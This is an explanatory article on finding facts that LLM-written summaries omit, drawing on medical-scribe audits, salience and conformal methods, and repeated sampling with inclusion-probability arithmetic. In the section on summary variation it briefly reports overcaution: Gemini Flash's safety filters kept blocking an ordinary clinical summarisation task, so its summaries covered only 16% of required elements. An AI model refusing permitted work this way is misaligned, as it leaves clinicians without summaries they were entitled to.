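# Finding what a model left out by comparing repeated outputs

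## What an omission is and how common it is

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write many of the summaries that people read instead of a longer original, such as a recorded medical consultation, a hospital record or the log of another AI system's work. An omission is a fact that the original contained and the reader needed, but that the summary left out. Summaries can also contain statements that the original does not support, which researchers call hallucinations or fabrications.

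*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from an audit of medical note-writing software. A clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis and gave advice to match. The software's note included the advice but not the diagnosis. A colleague could check all the advice against the recording and find it accurate, yet still not learn from the note what the clinician thought the patient had.

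### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The material that a model has to condense | The recording of the consultation |
| Digest | The model's condensation, which someone reads instead of the source | The note in the patient's record |
| Fact unit | One short statement that a checker can judge present or absent by itself | "The clinician suspects gastroenteritis" |
| Omission | A fact that the source contains, that the digest's purpose required, and that the digest lacks | The diagnosis |
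| Fabrication | A statement that the source does not support | In the same audit, a patient whose name was inaudible appears as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Coverage | The share of required fact units that a digest contains, sometimes with more weight on the important ones | A note that needed ten units and has nine: 90% |

An omission detector's detection rate is the share of digests with a known omission that it flags. If it flags 30 out of 100 such digests, the rate is 30%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of complete digests that it wrongly flags, such as 5 out of 100. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a detector that flags every digest has a detection rate of 100%.

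Both also depend on the threshold at which the detector raises a flag. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the detector scores a random flawed item as more suspect than a random sound one. Suppose two flawed digests get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two complete ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The flawed digest has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of one flawed and one complete digest, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

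### How much of the fact is gone

The gastroenteritis note leaves out a whole fact, but often a note includes the fact and leaves out a qualification or a number. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, give the example of a physical examination section that covers the ears without recording which ear. A missing number can be worse, because it can make the note false. In one consultation from the audit by Fox and colleagues, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note left out "two" and misstated the dose as "500mg up to four times daily". Whether this counts as an omission or an error of content depends on whether the checker is counting fact units or reading sentences.

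A detector's design can also make it miss this sort of loss. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built a detector for summaries of hospital stays. It gives each source sentence one of three labels: absent from the summary, indirectly related to it, or directly included. A sentence is "indirectly related" if it supports something in the summary but adds a value, a timing or a method that the summary lacks. The detector flags only sentences labelled "absent", so it doesn't flag a summary that leaves out only a number.

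Some omitted facts survive as a hint elsewhere in the text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, deleted one known fact at a time from clinical notes and graded what was left of it. They call a remaining piece of the deleted statement a "fragment trace", and a second, independent mention, usually under another heading, a "restatement trace". In one note, for example, a finding is missing from the examination section but still appears in the doctor's overall impression. About a third of the 1,791 facts the team mapped appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the team's checks.

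Annotation schemes differ on whether a fact counts as omitted if it appears elsewhere in the note. The reviewers in the *One note in three* audit accepted a mention anywhere. Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 alleged omissions that those reviewers had rejected and found that 10 had been rejected for this reason. Other schemes require the fact to be in its proper section, where a hurried reader will look for it, and would have counted some of those 10 as omissions. Partial mentions are harder to judge because a reader who doesn't already know the fact may not recognise it.

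### Why an omission is harder to check than a fabrication

A checker can test for a fabrication by taking a sentence in the digest and looking for support in the source. An omission leaves no such sentence, and Lin and colleagues describe the difficulty as having no fixed set of claims to verify. The checker has to read the source, decide which facts are salient (important enough for the digest's purpose), and then see whether the digest includes them.

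The middle step is the hard one, because most of what a summary leaves out should be left out. Lin and colleagues had a model compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital records with the summaries that clinicians had written of the same stays, and 63.5% of the sentences had no counterpart in the summary. Absence alone is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. Someone has to decide what belonged in the summary, and two competent people will decide differently.

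Biro and colleagues add a psychological reason. Spotting a wrong statement takes recognition, since the text is in front of the clinician, while spotting a missing one takes recall of the conversation, perhaps several patients later. This is plausible, but the evidence for people is thinner than one might expect. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. (AI models in the reviewing role do show a large gap between the two.)

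An incomplete answer to an open question is a related but different problem. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a system's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. One expert judged an answer about the shake-down testing of a microphone array "accurate but incomplete" because it never mentioned the primary test. The expert was drawing on knowledge of the project gained over a career, while the system wrote from passages retrieved by its search step, which may not have included the test. With a digest, the source is available, so anyone who suspects that a fact is missing can look for it there. Collecting candidate facts from several outputs is useful because they can be checked in this way.

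### How often omissions occur

Nearly all counts of omissions come from medicine, where errors are audited. The clinician who signs a note is responsible for it, a recorded consultation gives the auditor a complete source, and NHS England requires any organisation that adopts a note-writing product to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. Nobody has comparable figures for most other kinds of summary, and the medical percentages should not be used as estimates for them.

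Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who were developing such a product, report the largest sentence-by-sentence count in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They generated 450 notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations and recruited 50 doctors to annotate them. Two doctors reviewed each transcript and its note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The published rates are 3.45% for omission and 1.47% for fabrication, which looks like a little over two omissions for every fabrication.

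The doctors marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.5%) as wrongly left out and 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.5%) as fabricated. These percentages aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. Per note, there were about 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 fabricated ones, a ratio of about nine to one. The ratio falls to between three and four to one for errors that the doctors judged could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which included 286 omissions and 84 fabrications.

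The averages also pool 18 different set-ups, some of which failed. Over 25 consultations each, serious omissions ranged from 10 with one of the better prompts to 47 when the model had to extract a list of facts and then write the note from that list.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) is often quoted as finding 46 omissions and 5 fabrications in 147 summaries. Those figures count comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego, who tried out a tool that summarises a patient's earlier notes and commented as they saw fit. Two reviewers then sorted the comments, so omissions that the physicians didn't notice were not counted. In one comment, a physician wrote that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, which was mentioned in one of the summarised notes but not in the summary.

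Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, mainly the tool's capacity of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), which kept some notes out of the summary. The model never received those notes, so strictly speaking it did not omit them. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models can take in far more text.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 from the same year, so its results are also dated. Pairs of emergency-medicine residents checked summaries of 100 visits and found that 47% omitted relevant information and 42% contained a fabrication. The fabrication rate is probably inflated, because in the most common type, with 15 cases, the model filled in words that the researchers had blanked out to protect patients' identities. Most errors looked harmless, with a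 mean score of 0.57 on a seven-point scale of potential harm. Two omissions scored 4, which means potential for permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency protocol for stroke, and the other left out an eye pressure measurement.

Newer models still omit things. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays and showed two clinicians the ten most likely omissions that their detector found in each summary. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. The review included no decoys, so the clinicians may have confirmed some omissions only because the detector had flagged them.

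Clinicians also leave things out. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies.

### The census of deployed products, and why the counts disagree

Fox and colleagues ran three commercial "scribes", products that listen to or read a consultation and draft the note, on the same 142 consultations, producing 565 notes. AI models searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else, and proposed 13,678 candidate errors. The 5,898 that seemed important enough went to two models from different developers, which were told to refute each one if they could defensibly do so. A third model broke ties. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes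 had at least one verified failure. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a link to the patient's record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%.

Of the 618 findings, 143 were omissions, which affected 15.4% of the notes. The dropped diagnoses form a cluster of 53 findings, all from one product and spread over both of its note formats. This looks more like a systematic omission, which recurs in output after output, than a random one that another attempt would have fixed.

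Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, far below the share reported in earlier audits. Biro and colleagues had medical residents read scripted consultations to two products and then look for errors in the 44 resulting notes. Omissions accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Across the audits that Fox and colleagues collected, the share ranged from 54% to 86%. One exception is *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), which reports 10 omissions and 36 errors of content among 2,160 data points for a scribe that could see the medicines as well as hear about them.

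The strictness of the review explains a good deal of this. Fox and colleagues took 1,295 of their candidates, from 115 notes, and had one of the two models review them again on the same evidence with a different instruction. The model had upheld 9.3% when told to refute whatever it defensibly could. It upheld 79.0% when told to apply the standard of an informal read before signing, and the share of notes with at least one failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A strict standard also rejects a larger share of omissions than of fabrications, because a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact was not needed, while a fabricated name can be checked against the transcript. The reviewing models upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications and 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. If the survival rates had been equal, omission would have been the largest class in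 the census.

The rate also depends on which model judges the notes. With the same strict instruction, the other developer's model flagged 54.8% of those 115 notes, about twice as many. Two clinicians who checked samples of the census agreed with 32 of the 33 verified findings they saw, but they also considered all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real failures. Perhaps the reviewing models were very strict, or perhaps clinicians tend to accept any flag they are shown; the samples can't distinguish between these explanations.

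Two counts can use the same unit and still not be comparable. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026), physicians graded 356 AI drafts of their own clinic notes and reported an accidental omission in 18%. That is close to the census's 15.4%, although busy physicians grading their own notes probably miss some omissions. Lin and colleagues' 24 in 25 is also the share of summaries with at least one omission, but their sources were whole hospital stays of about 580 sentences each. Their clinicians were also given ten suspected omissions per summary to confirm, whereas the census's reviewers were told to refute them.

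## Deciding what the digest had to contain

Competent auditors can disagree about whether a missing fact belonged in a digest, so they need a standard, preferably one they chose before reading the digest. The standard can come from a list the users write, a severity rubric, past human summaries, a model's own scores, or the effect that losing a fact would have on a later decision.

### A list written in advance

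The simplest standard is a list of required facts from the people who will use the digest. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, asked senior physicians to name three facts per hospital stay that a discharge summary must not leave out, for example that a patient would return the following week for removal of a skin cancer. Ten models then voted on whether a model-written summary included each fact. Given such a list, models can check a summary about as well as a doctor can. For one summarising system, the models' verdicts agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A single physician, compared with the other six, averaged 0.67.

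Writing the list takes a senior physician's time for every patient, and three facts don't cover much. The typical patient had 12 progress notes, so a summary could contain all three facts and still leave out a drug allergy. The physicians also picked the facts after reading a colleague's discharge summary, so a fact missing from that summary was unlikely to reach the list.

A list for a whole type of document takes less work per digest. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) scored summaries of civil rights lawsuits against 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. But 78% of the expert-written summaries contained facts outside the list, 6.8 of them on average, such as the fact that the case is closed. An omission detector that used only the 26 items would miss the loss of such a fact. Giving the list to the summariser doesn't prevent omissions either. Gemini 2.5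 Pro, the best of the 12 models tested, had all 26 definitions in its prompt and still recovered only 55% of the listed content.

The 26 items come from *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark whose developers also tried having models write the lists. The models missed items that experts had included and added unsuitable ones. For example, GPT-4o's list for legal summaries had an item on whether a legal expert had peer-reviewed the summary. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) instead built a list from users' feedback on a deployed medical scribe, with data from over 21,000 consultations. This list predicted human ratings of notes better than the baseline lists did. The weakness of this approach is that users can only complain about the omissions they notice.

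### A severity rubric

A list of required facts doesn't show how much each one matters, so Fox and colleagues wanted to grade every fact in their set of clinical notes with deleted facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. They first had two models from different generations of the same family grade 171 details without written definitions of the grades. The models agreed on 66% of the details, but chance would have produced about 59% agreement, so kappa was only 0.177. Of the 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical, which accounted for most of the disagreements.

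The team then wrote a rubric with examples and tests to apply in a fixed order. A fact is critical if a competent clinician would plausibly act differently without it, or if omitting it removes a safeguard, as with an allergy. It is supporting if omitting it materially weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who is unsure between two grades chooses the lower one. Using this rubric, two models from different families agreed with a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details.

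Both the graders and the items changed between the two measurements, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the rubric. When Fox and colleagues applied the rubric in the original matched-item design, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is probably a fairer estimate of the agreement it produces. An independent clinician who graded 12 findings blind matched the rubric's grades on nine and was one grade away on the other three.

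Grading 880 facts against a rubric with two models cost only $44. But a rubric can make graders agree by biasing them all in the same direction. One of the models graded 64% of 472 details as critical with the rubric, compared with 51% without it. Only 54 of the 613 facts graded for the main benchmark were rated peripheral, partly because an earlier step had already picked out most of the candidates as important. When about nine in ten facts are rated above peripheral, the grades are little help in deciding what a short digest can leave out.

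### Importance learned from past summaries

Hospitals have years of summaries in which clinicians decided what to include. OmitEHR, the detector that Lin and colleagues built, learns from those decisions. It works in four steps:

1. **Label old records.** GPT-5-mini compared every sentence in the notes from 5,000 hospital stays with the "brief hospital course", the narrative that a clinician had written about the same stay. A sentence counted as salient if the narrative stated it or made a claim that it supported.
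2. **Train a salience model.** A much smaller model learned to predict these labels from a sentence's wording, its place in the record, how often it recurs and the sentences around it. For a new stay, it estimates the chance that a clinician would include each sentence.
3. **Check coverage.** A language model takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and judges whether the new summary covers each one.
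4. **Flag the gaps.** The system lists the uncovered sentences, most salient first.

The labelling had a one-time cost of $678. After that, screening a summary takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents, about a sixth of the price of having a language model score every sentence.

Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches in their blinded review of 25 summaries. For each summary, the clinicians judged the top ten candidates from OmitEHR and the top ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini scored importance. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.3 from the other pipeline. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.8 and 0.7, respectively. The review had no decoys, which probably inflated all four averages, but this applied to both pipelines, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the averages themselves. OmitEHR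 had no advantage when only the top-ranked candidate for each summary was counted. At least one clinician confirmed 48% of those candidates from OmitEHR and 52% from the other pipeline.

Deciding which facts mattered was still the weak step. At least one clinician rejected 179 of the OmitEHR candidates, and for 146 of those, an objection was that the fact was clinically unimportant. The clinicians also agreed only moderately on which candidates were omissions (kappa 0.43).

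Nobody counted the omissions that OmitEHR failed to flag. It checks coverage of at most 100 sentences, so it can't flag the omission of any others. In the test records, the top 100 contained on average only 52% of the sentences labelled salient. The labels are also noisy. On 300 sentences, GPT-5-mini's labels agreed with those of two clinicians at kappas of 0.45 and 0.41, while the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.65.

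A more basic problem is that past summaries have gaps of their own. *A Closed-Loop Audit of Electronic Discharge Summary Completeness and Safety Netting* covers 100 surgical discharge summaries from a military hospital in Jordan. None listed the symptoms that should send the patient back for help, and 49 lacked a final diagnosis. A model that learned from these summaries would learn to leave out warning signs. Gaps can also be subtler. In *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents*, most items were nearly always present, but 13 of 82 summaries lacked a reason for a change of medication.

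Human summaries also include facts that a model had no way of knowing. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, split physicians' discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays into 33,522 facts and had a model look for each one in the earlier notes. It found support for only 18.8%. The rest may come from conversations, clinical judgement or plans made at discharge. The check required a single passage to support the whole fact, so it probably missed some facts pieced together from several notes. Still, a digest that reproduced every supported fact would have scored only 18.8% for coverage against the physicians' summaries. OmitEHR avoids this problem because it labels sentences in the source, so every candidate omission was in the source.

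### Importance scored by a model

Where no archive of past summaries exists, a language model can score each source sentence for importance. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) reports only a weak to moderate match between what models treat as important and what people consider important. The scores also have no natural cut-off, so it is unclear whether a sentence scored at 0.6, for example, belongs in the digest.

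*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled examples to choose the cut-off for a summary built from the source's own sentences. The method starts from a calibration set, here 100 documents in which the important sentences are already known. Suppose the user wants to keep at least 80% of the important sentences in 90% of documents. For each calibration document, the method finds the highest cut-off that would still keep 80% of its important sentences. It takes the tenth lowest of these 100 cut-offs as the threshold. In a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above the threshold.

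The new document has a highest safe cut-off too, although nobody knows what it is. If the document resembles the calibration set, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the other 100. The chance that it falls below the tenth lowest is 10/101, or just under 10%, and only then does the method discard too much. More generally, for n calibration documents, a tolerated failure rate α and a target share β, the threshold is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th lowest cut-off, and

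P(share of important sentences kept ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α.

"Resembles" here means that the calibration documents and the new one are exchangeable, so shuffling them would not change their joint probability. A new note template or a move to another hospital can break this assumption. The guarantee is an average over documents, so it doesn't give the odds for any particular one. It is also only as good as the labels. A doctor and an administrator may want different facts from the same hospital stay, so each can label a calibration set and get a separate threshold.

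The guarantee doesn't ensure that the result is short. In transcripts of earnings calls, about 10% of sentences were important. With both targets at 80%, the best scorer let the method remove only 37% of the text, so most of the sentences it kept were unimportant. The guarantee also covers only verbatim sentences. When Kuwahara and colleagues had a model rewrite the extract into smoother prose, some important content disappeared again.

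*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to omissions in summaries a model has already written. A judge model rates each source sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage by the summary. CARE flags a sentence if its average importance is high enough and its average coverage low enough. It has to choose the two cut-offs together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance cut-off alone and then added a coverage filter, the average share of omissions missed ranged from 19% to 50% across five datasets, against a target of 15%.

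CARE therefore tests pairs of cut-offs on the calibration documents in a fixed order, from lenient to strict. It stops at the first pair that fails a statistical test and uses whichever earlier pair produced the fewest flags. This gives 95% confidence that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions go unflagged. These settings require at least 19 labelled documents.

The method met its target on all five datasets, but on the three with long sources it flagged between 62% and 72% of all source sentences, which would save a reviewer little reading. The labels seem to contribute at least as much to this problem as the scorers, which Bedi and colleagues want improved. In one dataset of discharge summaries, the sources were ten times as long as the summaries, yet GPT-5, which produced the labels using a human summary as its guide, marked 61% of the source sentences as wrongly omitted.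 Even a perfect scorer would have had to flag about half the record to catch 85% of those sentences.

The guarantee holds only for the labels it is based on. Two clinicians labelled 15 short consultations, and the same flags missed 6.7% of the omissions one clinician identified and 21.0% of those the other identified. The sample is small, but the second figure is above the 15% target.

Flags can still help reviewers. Across 75 reviews, three clinicians found 50.4% of the labelled omissions when working without CARE. With CARE, their own highlights and the flags together covered 79.0%, in the same time. Much of that gain comes from counting CARE's flags in the total. The clinicians' own highlights rose to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). On the longest records, CARE cost about $0.87 per document.

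### Effect on a later decision

Whether a fact belongs can also depend on what a reader would do with it. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to the part of a clinical note that records the patient's history, which doctors use to work out possible diagnoses. GPT-4 reads the conversation and lists up to ten diagnoses. It also extracts the facts, identifies those missing from the summary and grades each by its importance for the diagnosis. Critical facts get a weight of 1, important ones 0.5 and all others 0.1.

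In one example, a woman reported fatigue and dizziness. The summary left out her low haemoglobin (1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), a trip to Vermont (0.1), two cheeseburgers (0.1) and her lack of breathing trouble (0.1), for a total of 1.8.

General importance favours the most likely diagnoses, so MED-OMIT adds a second weight for facts that are the only evidence of a bodily mechanism. The model groups the facts that support or refute each diagnosis by the mechanism they point to. A fact in a group of size |S| gets a weight of 1/|S|, so a fact alone in its group gets 1. Pain and swelling at the same joint both suggest inflammation, and a doctor who sees one can manage without the other, so each gets 0.5. A fact's final weight is the higher of its two weights, and the document's score is the sum of the final weights of all omitted facts.

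The weight of the trip to Vermont depends heavily on the simulated diagnoses. If the model lists Lyme disease, the trip could be the only supporting fact in its group and weigh 1. Otherwise, its weight stays at 0.1, and the doctor loses the clue that might have suggested Lyme disease. The sum can also be misleading, since ten trivial omissions weigh as much as one critical one.

Three doctors checked 330 facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89% of the time on its importance. Most of the questions had pre-filled answers that the doctors could change, so some of this agreement may come from doctors going along with what they were shown. The grouping step was less dependable. In one case GPT-4 counted back pain at a desk as evidence against fibromyalgia, because that condition usually causes widespread pain.

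Schumacher and colleagues could simulate the later decision because it is obvious which decision a patient history informs. Many digests serve several readers who make different decisions, and each decision would need its own simulation and set of weights.

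## How much repeated outputs differ and how many to draw

Few readers have a list of the facts a particular digest should include, and compiling one would take longer than reading the source. An easier way to find possible omissions is to have the model condense the same source several more times. Each output is a sample from the many digests the model could have written. If a second sample mentions a drug allergy that the first one lacks, the reader can look it up in the source and judge whether the first should have included it. This only works for facts that appear in some samples but not others, so it matters why outputs differ and by how much.

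### Why the same request gives different digests

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One pick can affect all the text that follows. For example, a summary that opens with a patient's symptoms may mention different facts from one that opens with the test results.

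The temperature setting controls how strongly the picks favour likely tokens. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 94% and 6%, and at 2 they become 67% and 33%. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same request should always give the same text.

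A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

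The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of the additions depends on the size of the batch. Other users' requests can therefore shift the probabilities very slightly, which is enough to change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. When the lab kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

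Hardware has a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one pair of answers, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% on one set-up but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, so the next word changed from "know" to "have". One reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation, but people who use a model through a company's servers can't usually choose that. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) reports that a prompt can still give one output when run alone and another when run in a batch.

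Fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random picks, doesn't solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the picks repeatable but not the arithmetic. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments twice, both times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The two sets of issues matched with an F1 score of 78.3%, where 100% means identical sets. Two human experts matched at 88.1%.

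Temperature zero therefore does not guarantee that a digest is repeatable. It is also a poor setting for drawing samples, because the outputs diverge only where two tokens are almost equally likely.

### Inclusion probability

A fact's inclusion probability, p, is the chance that one sample mentions it, given a particular model, source, request and settings. An omission is random if p is well above zero, so that some samples mention the fact and others don't. It is systematic if p is zero or close to it, so that nearly every sample omits the fact. There is no sharp boundary between the two. Drawing more samples can reveal a random omission, but finding a systematic one requires changing the request, changing the model or checking the source.

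Average coverage doesn't show whether a model omits different facts each time or always the same ones. Suppose a digest needs ten facts. One model includes each with probability 0.5, and another always includes the same five and omits the rest. Both average 50% coverage. Five pooled samples would contain 9.7 of the ten facts on average for the first model, but only five for the second.

Inclusion probabilities also depend on temperature. Lower temperatures push many of them towards 0 or 1, and at temperature zero a perfectly repeatable system would include each fact either always or never. A fact that looks systematically omitted at temperature zero might appear in a good share of samples at 0.7.

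### How many samples reveal a missing fact

Suppose a digest lacks a fact with inclusion probability p. Each further sample lacks it with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, k of them all lack it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one mentions it is

P(revealed) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

To reach a chance of c, the reader needs ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) further samples, rounded up. For 95% and a small p, the number is roughly 3/p.

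| Inclusion probability | 3 further samples | 5 further samples | 10 further samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | 3 |
| 0.50 | 88% | 97% | over 99% | 5 |
| 0.22 | 53% | 71% | 92% | 13 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 5% | 10% | 299 |

Five further samples are a reasonable start for facts that the model includes about half the time, but little use for those it includes one time in twenty. They help most with facts it includes about 30% of the time. For such a fact, there is a 58% chance that the first digest omits it and at least one of the five further samples includes it. They help less with facts the model includes much more often, because the first digest seldom omits them, and with facts it includes much less often, because the further samples seldom include them either.

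A fact may be missing from five samples by chance rather than because the model systematically omits it. If each sample has a 45% chance of including the fact, all five will lack it about 5% of the time.

Using a model's average coverage as p in the formula greatly overestimates the share of missing facts that further samples will reveal. Suppose half of the required facts have a p of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is 0.5, for which the table gives 88% with three further samples. But nine in ten of the facts missing from the first digest will have a p of 0.1, so three further samples would reveal only 34% of everything missing.

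The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent, so each request needs a fresh conversation. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, found that feeding each answer back into the next request at a temperature of 0.7 raised the overlap in wording between GPT-4o mini's answers from 0.52 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Outputs that share an intermediate step aren't independent either. If the model extracts a list of facts and then writes five digests from that list, any fact missing from the list will be missing from all five.

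### How much summaries of the same source vary

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* measured variation claim by claim. Thirteen models, all since superseded, wrote five summaries of each document at each of five lengths, from 10 to 200 words, at a temperature of 0.3. Another model recorded which claims each summary contained. Agreement between summaries by the same model, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was about 0.80 for abstracts of clinical trials and 0.75 for meeting transcripts and sections of scientific papers. Agreement fell slightly as the summaries got longer, perhaps because longer summaries have room for some, but not all, of the moderately important facts.

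The models looked far more consistent by topic. The researchers scored how fully the summaries answered questions such as what a trial's main outcome was, then averaged the scores over many documents. These averages correlated at 0.98 between runs of the same model. So a model includes almost the same kinds of content in each run, even though the individual claims vary.

Those preferences correlate only weakly with experts' ratings (0.24 on average). For example, all three physicians on the panel gave statistically significant results the top rating of 5, but the prominence of those results in the summaries corresponded to 2.5 on the same scale. Asking again won't correct a preference like that, so some of the resulting omissions will be systematic.

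*Stochastic Incompleteness* (2026) describes an extreme case of random omission. Eight models each went through a 30-step conversation about one heart-attack patient 50 times. Each conversation ended with a summary that should have included 16 clinical elements. Only 22% of Llama 4 Scout's summaries mentioned the blocked coronary artery, although the model identified it correctly when asked directly. A reader whose summary omitted the artery would have needed 13 more summaries for a 95% chance of seeing it mentioned. The 100 summaries by the two Llama models contained no fabrications.

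Four of the other models included between 83% and 92% of the elements and varied little between samples. Gemini Flash was also very consistent, but it included only 16% because its safety filters kept blocking the task. Agreement between samples is therefore no evidence that they are complete.

One patient is too few to say how common Llama 4 Scout's instability is. Each trial also repeated the whole conversation, so differences in a model's earlier replies may explain some of the variation in its summaries.

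Two smaller tests fit the idea that each fact has its own inclusion probability. In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025), a model condensed one interview transcript ten times at various temperatures, and seven of the outputs included a limitation mentioned in the interview. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one paper eight times. The average similarity of the answers was about the same for every pair of runs (0.63 to 0.70) but differed a lot between questions. Answers varied more when the question required an assessment.

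### Why a stable score doesn't show stable content

Comparing only the scores of repeated summaries reveals little about what they omit, even with 100 summaries of the same document. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had three small models each write 100 summaries of every document in a set of 96 news stories, medical papers and Indian court judgments. They scored the summaries with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a human-written reference summary, and AlignScore, which measures how well the source supports the summary. A document's stability coefficient is 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest summary scores, and a model's coefficient is the lowest among its documents.

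The same set of summaries can look fairly stable or very unstable, depending on the score used. On news stories, Google's Gemma 3 had a coefficient of 0.80 by BERTScore but 0.003 by AlignScore. The AlignScore result means that at least one story had some summaries that scored close to 0 and others close to 1.

Neither coefficient shows which facts appear in some summaries but not others. Suppose one summary contains five of ten required facts and another contains the other five. If they get the same score, the coefficient indicates perfect stability, although the summaries share no required facts. Bhatnagar and colleagues reasonably assume that a difference in score reflects a difference in content, but equal scores don't imply equal content. Another problem is that AlignScore assesses only what a summary states, so a very short summary can score well.

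The team also directly measured the similarity of every pair of summaries, which is closer to what someone looking for omissions needs. But each pair gets a single score for the whole texts, so omitting one diagnosis may barely change it.

### What pooling several runs adds

Literature screening is a convenient test of pooling because each decision is either keep or discard. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the titles and abstracts of 1,131 papers and asked which might qualify for a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. Two runs with the same instructions kept 493 and 509 papers, including 82.6% and 82.9% of the 316 papers that proved eligible on a full reading. The runs differed on 94 papers, 29 of which were eligible, even though their totals were similar.

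Together, the two runs found 276 eligible papers, or 87.3% of the total. If every eligible paper had had the same inclusion probability of about 0.83, two independent runs should have found 97% and missed about nine papers. They missed 40, so most of the misses were systematic or nearly so, and a third identical run would probably have recovered few of them. The second run also added 55 papers to the first run's reading list, but only 15 of them were eligible.

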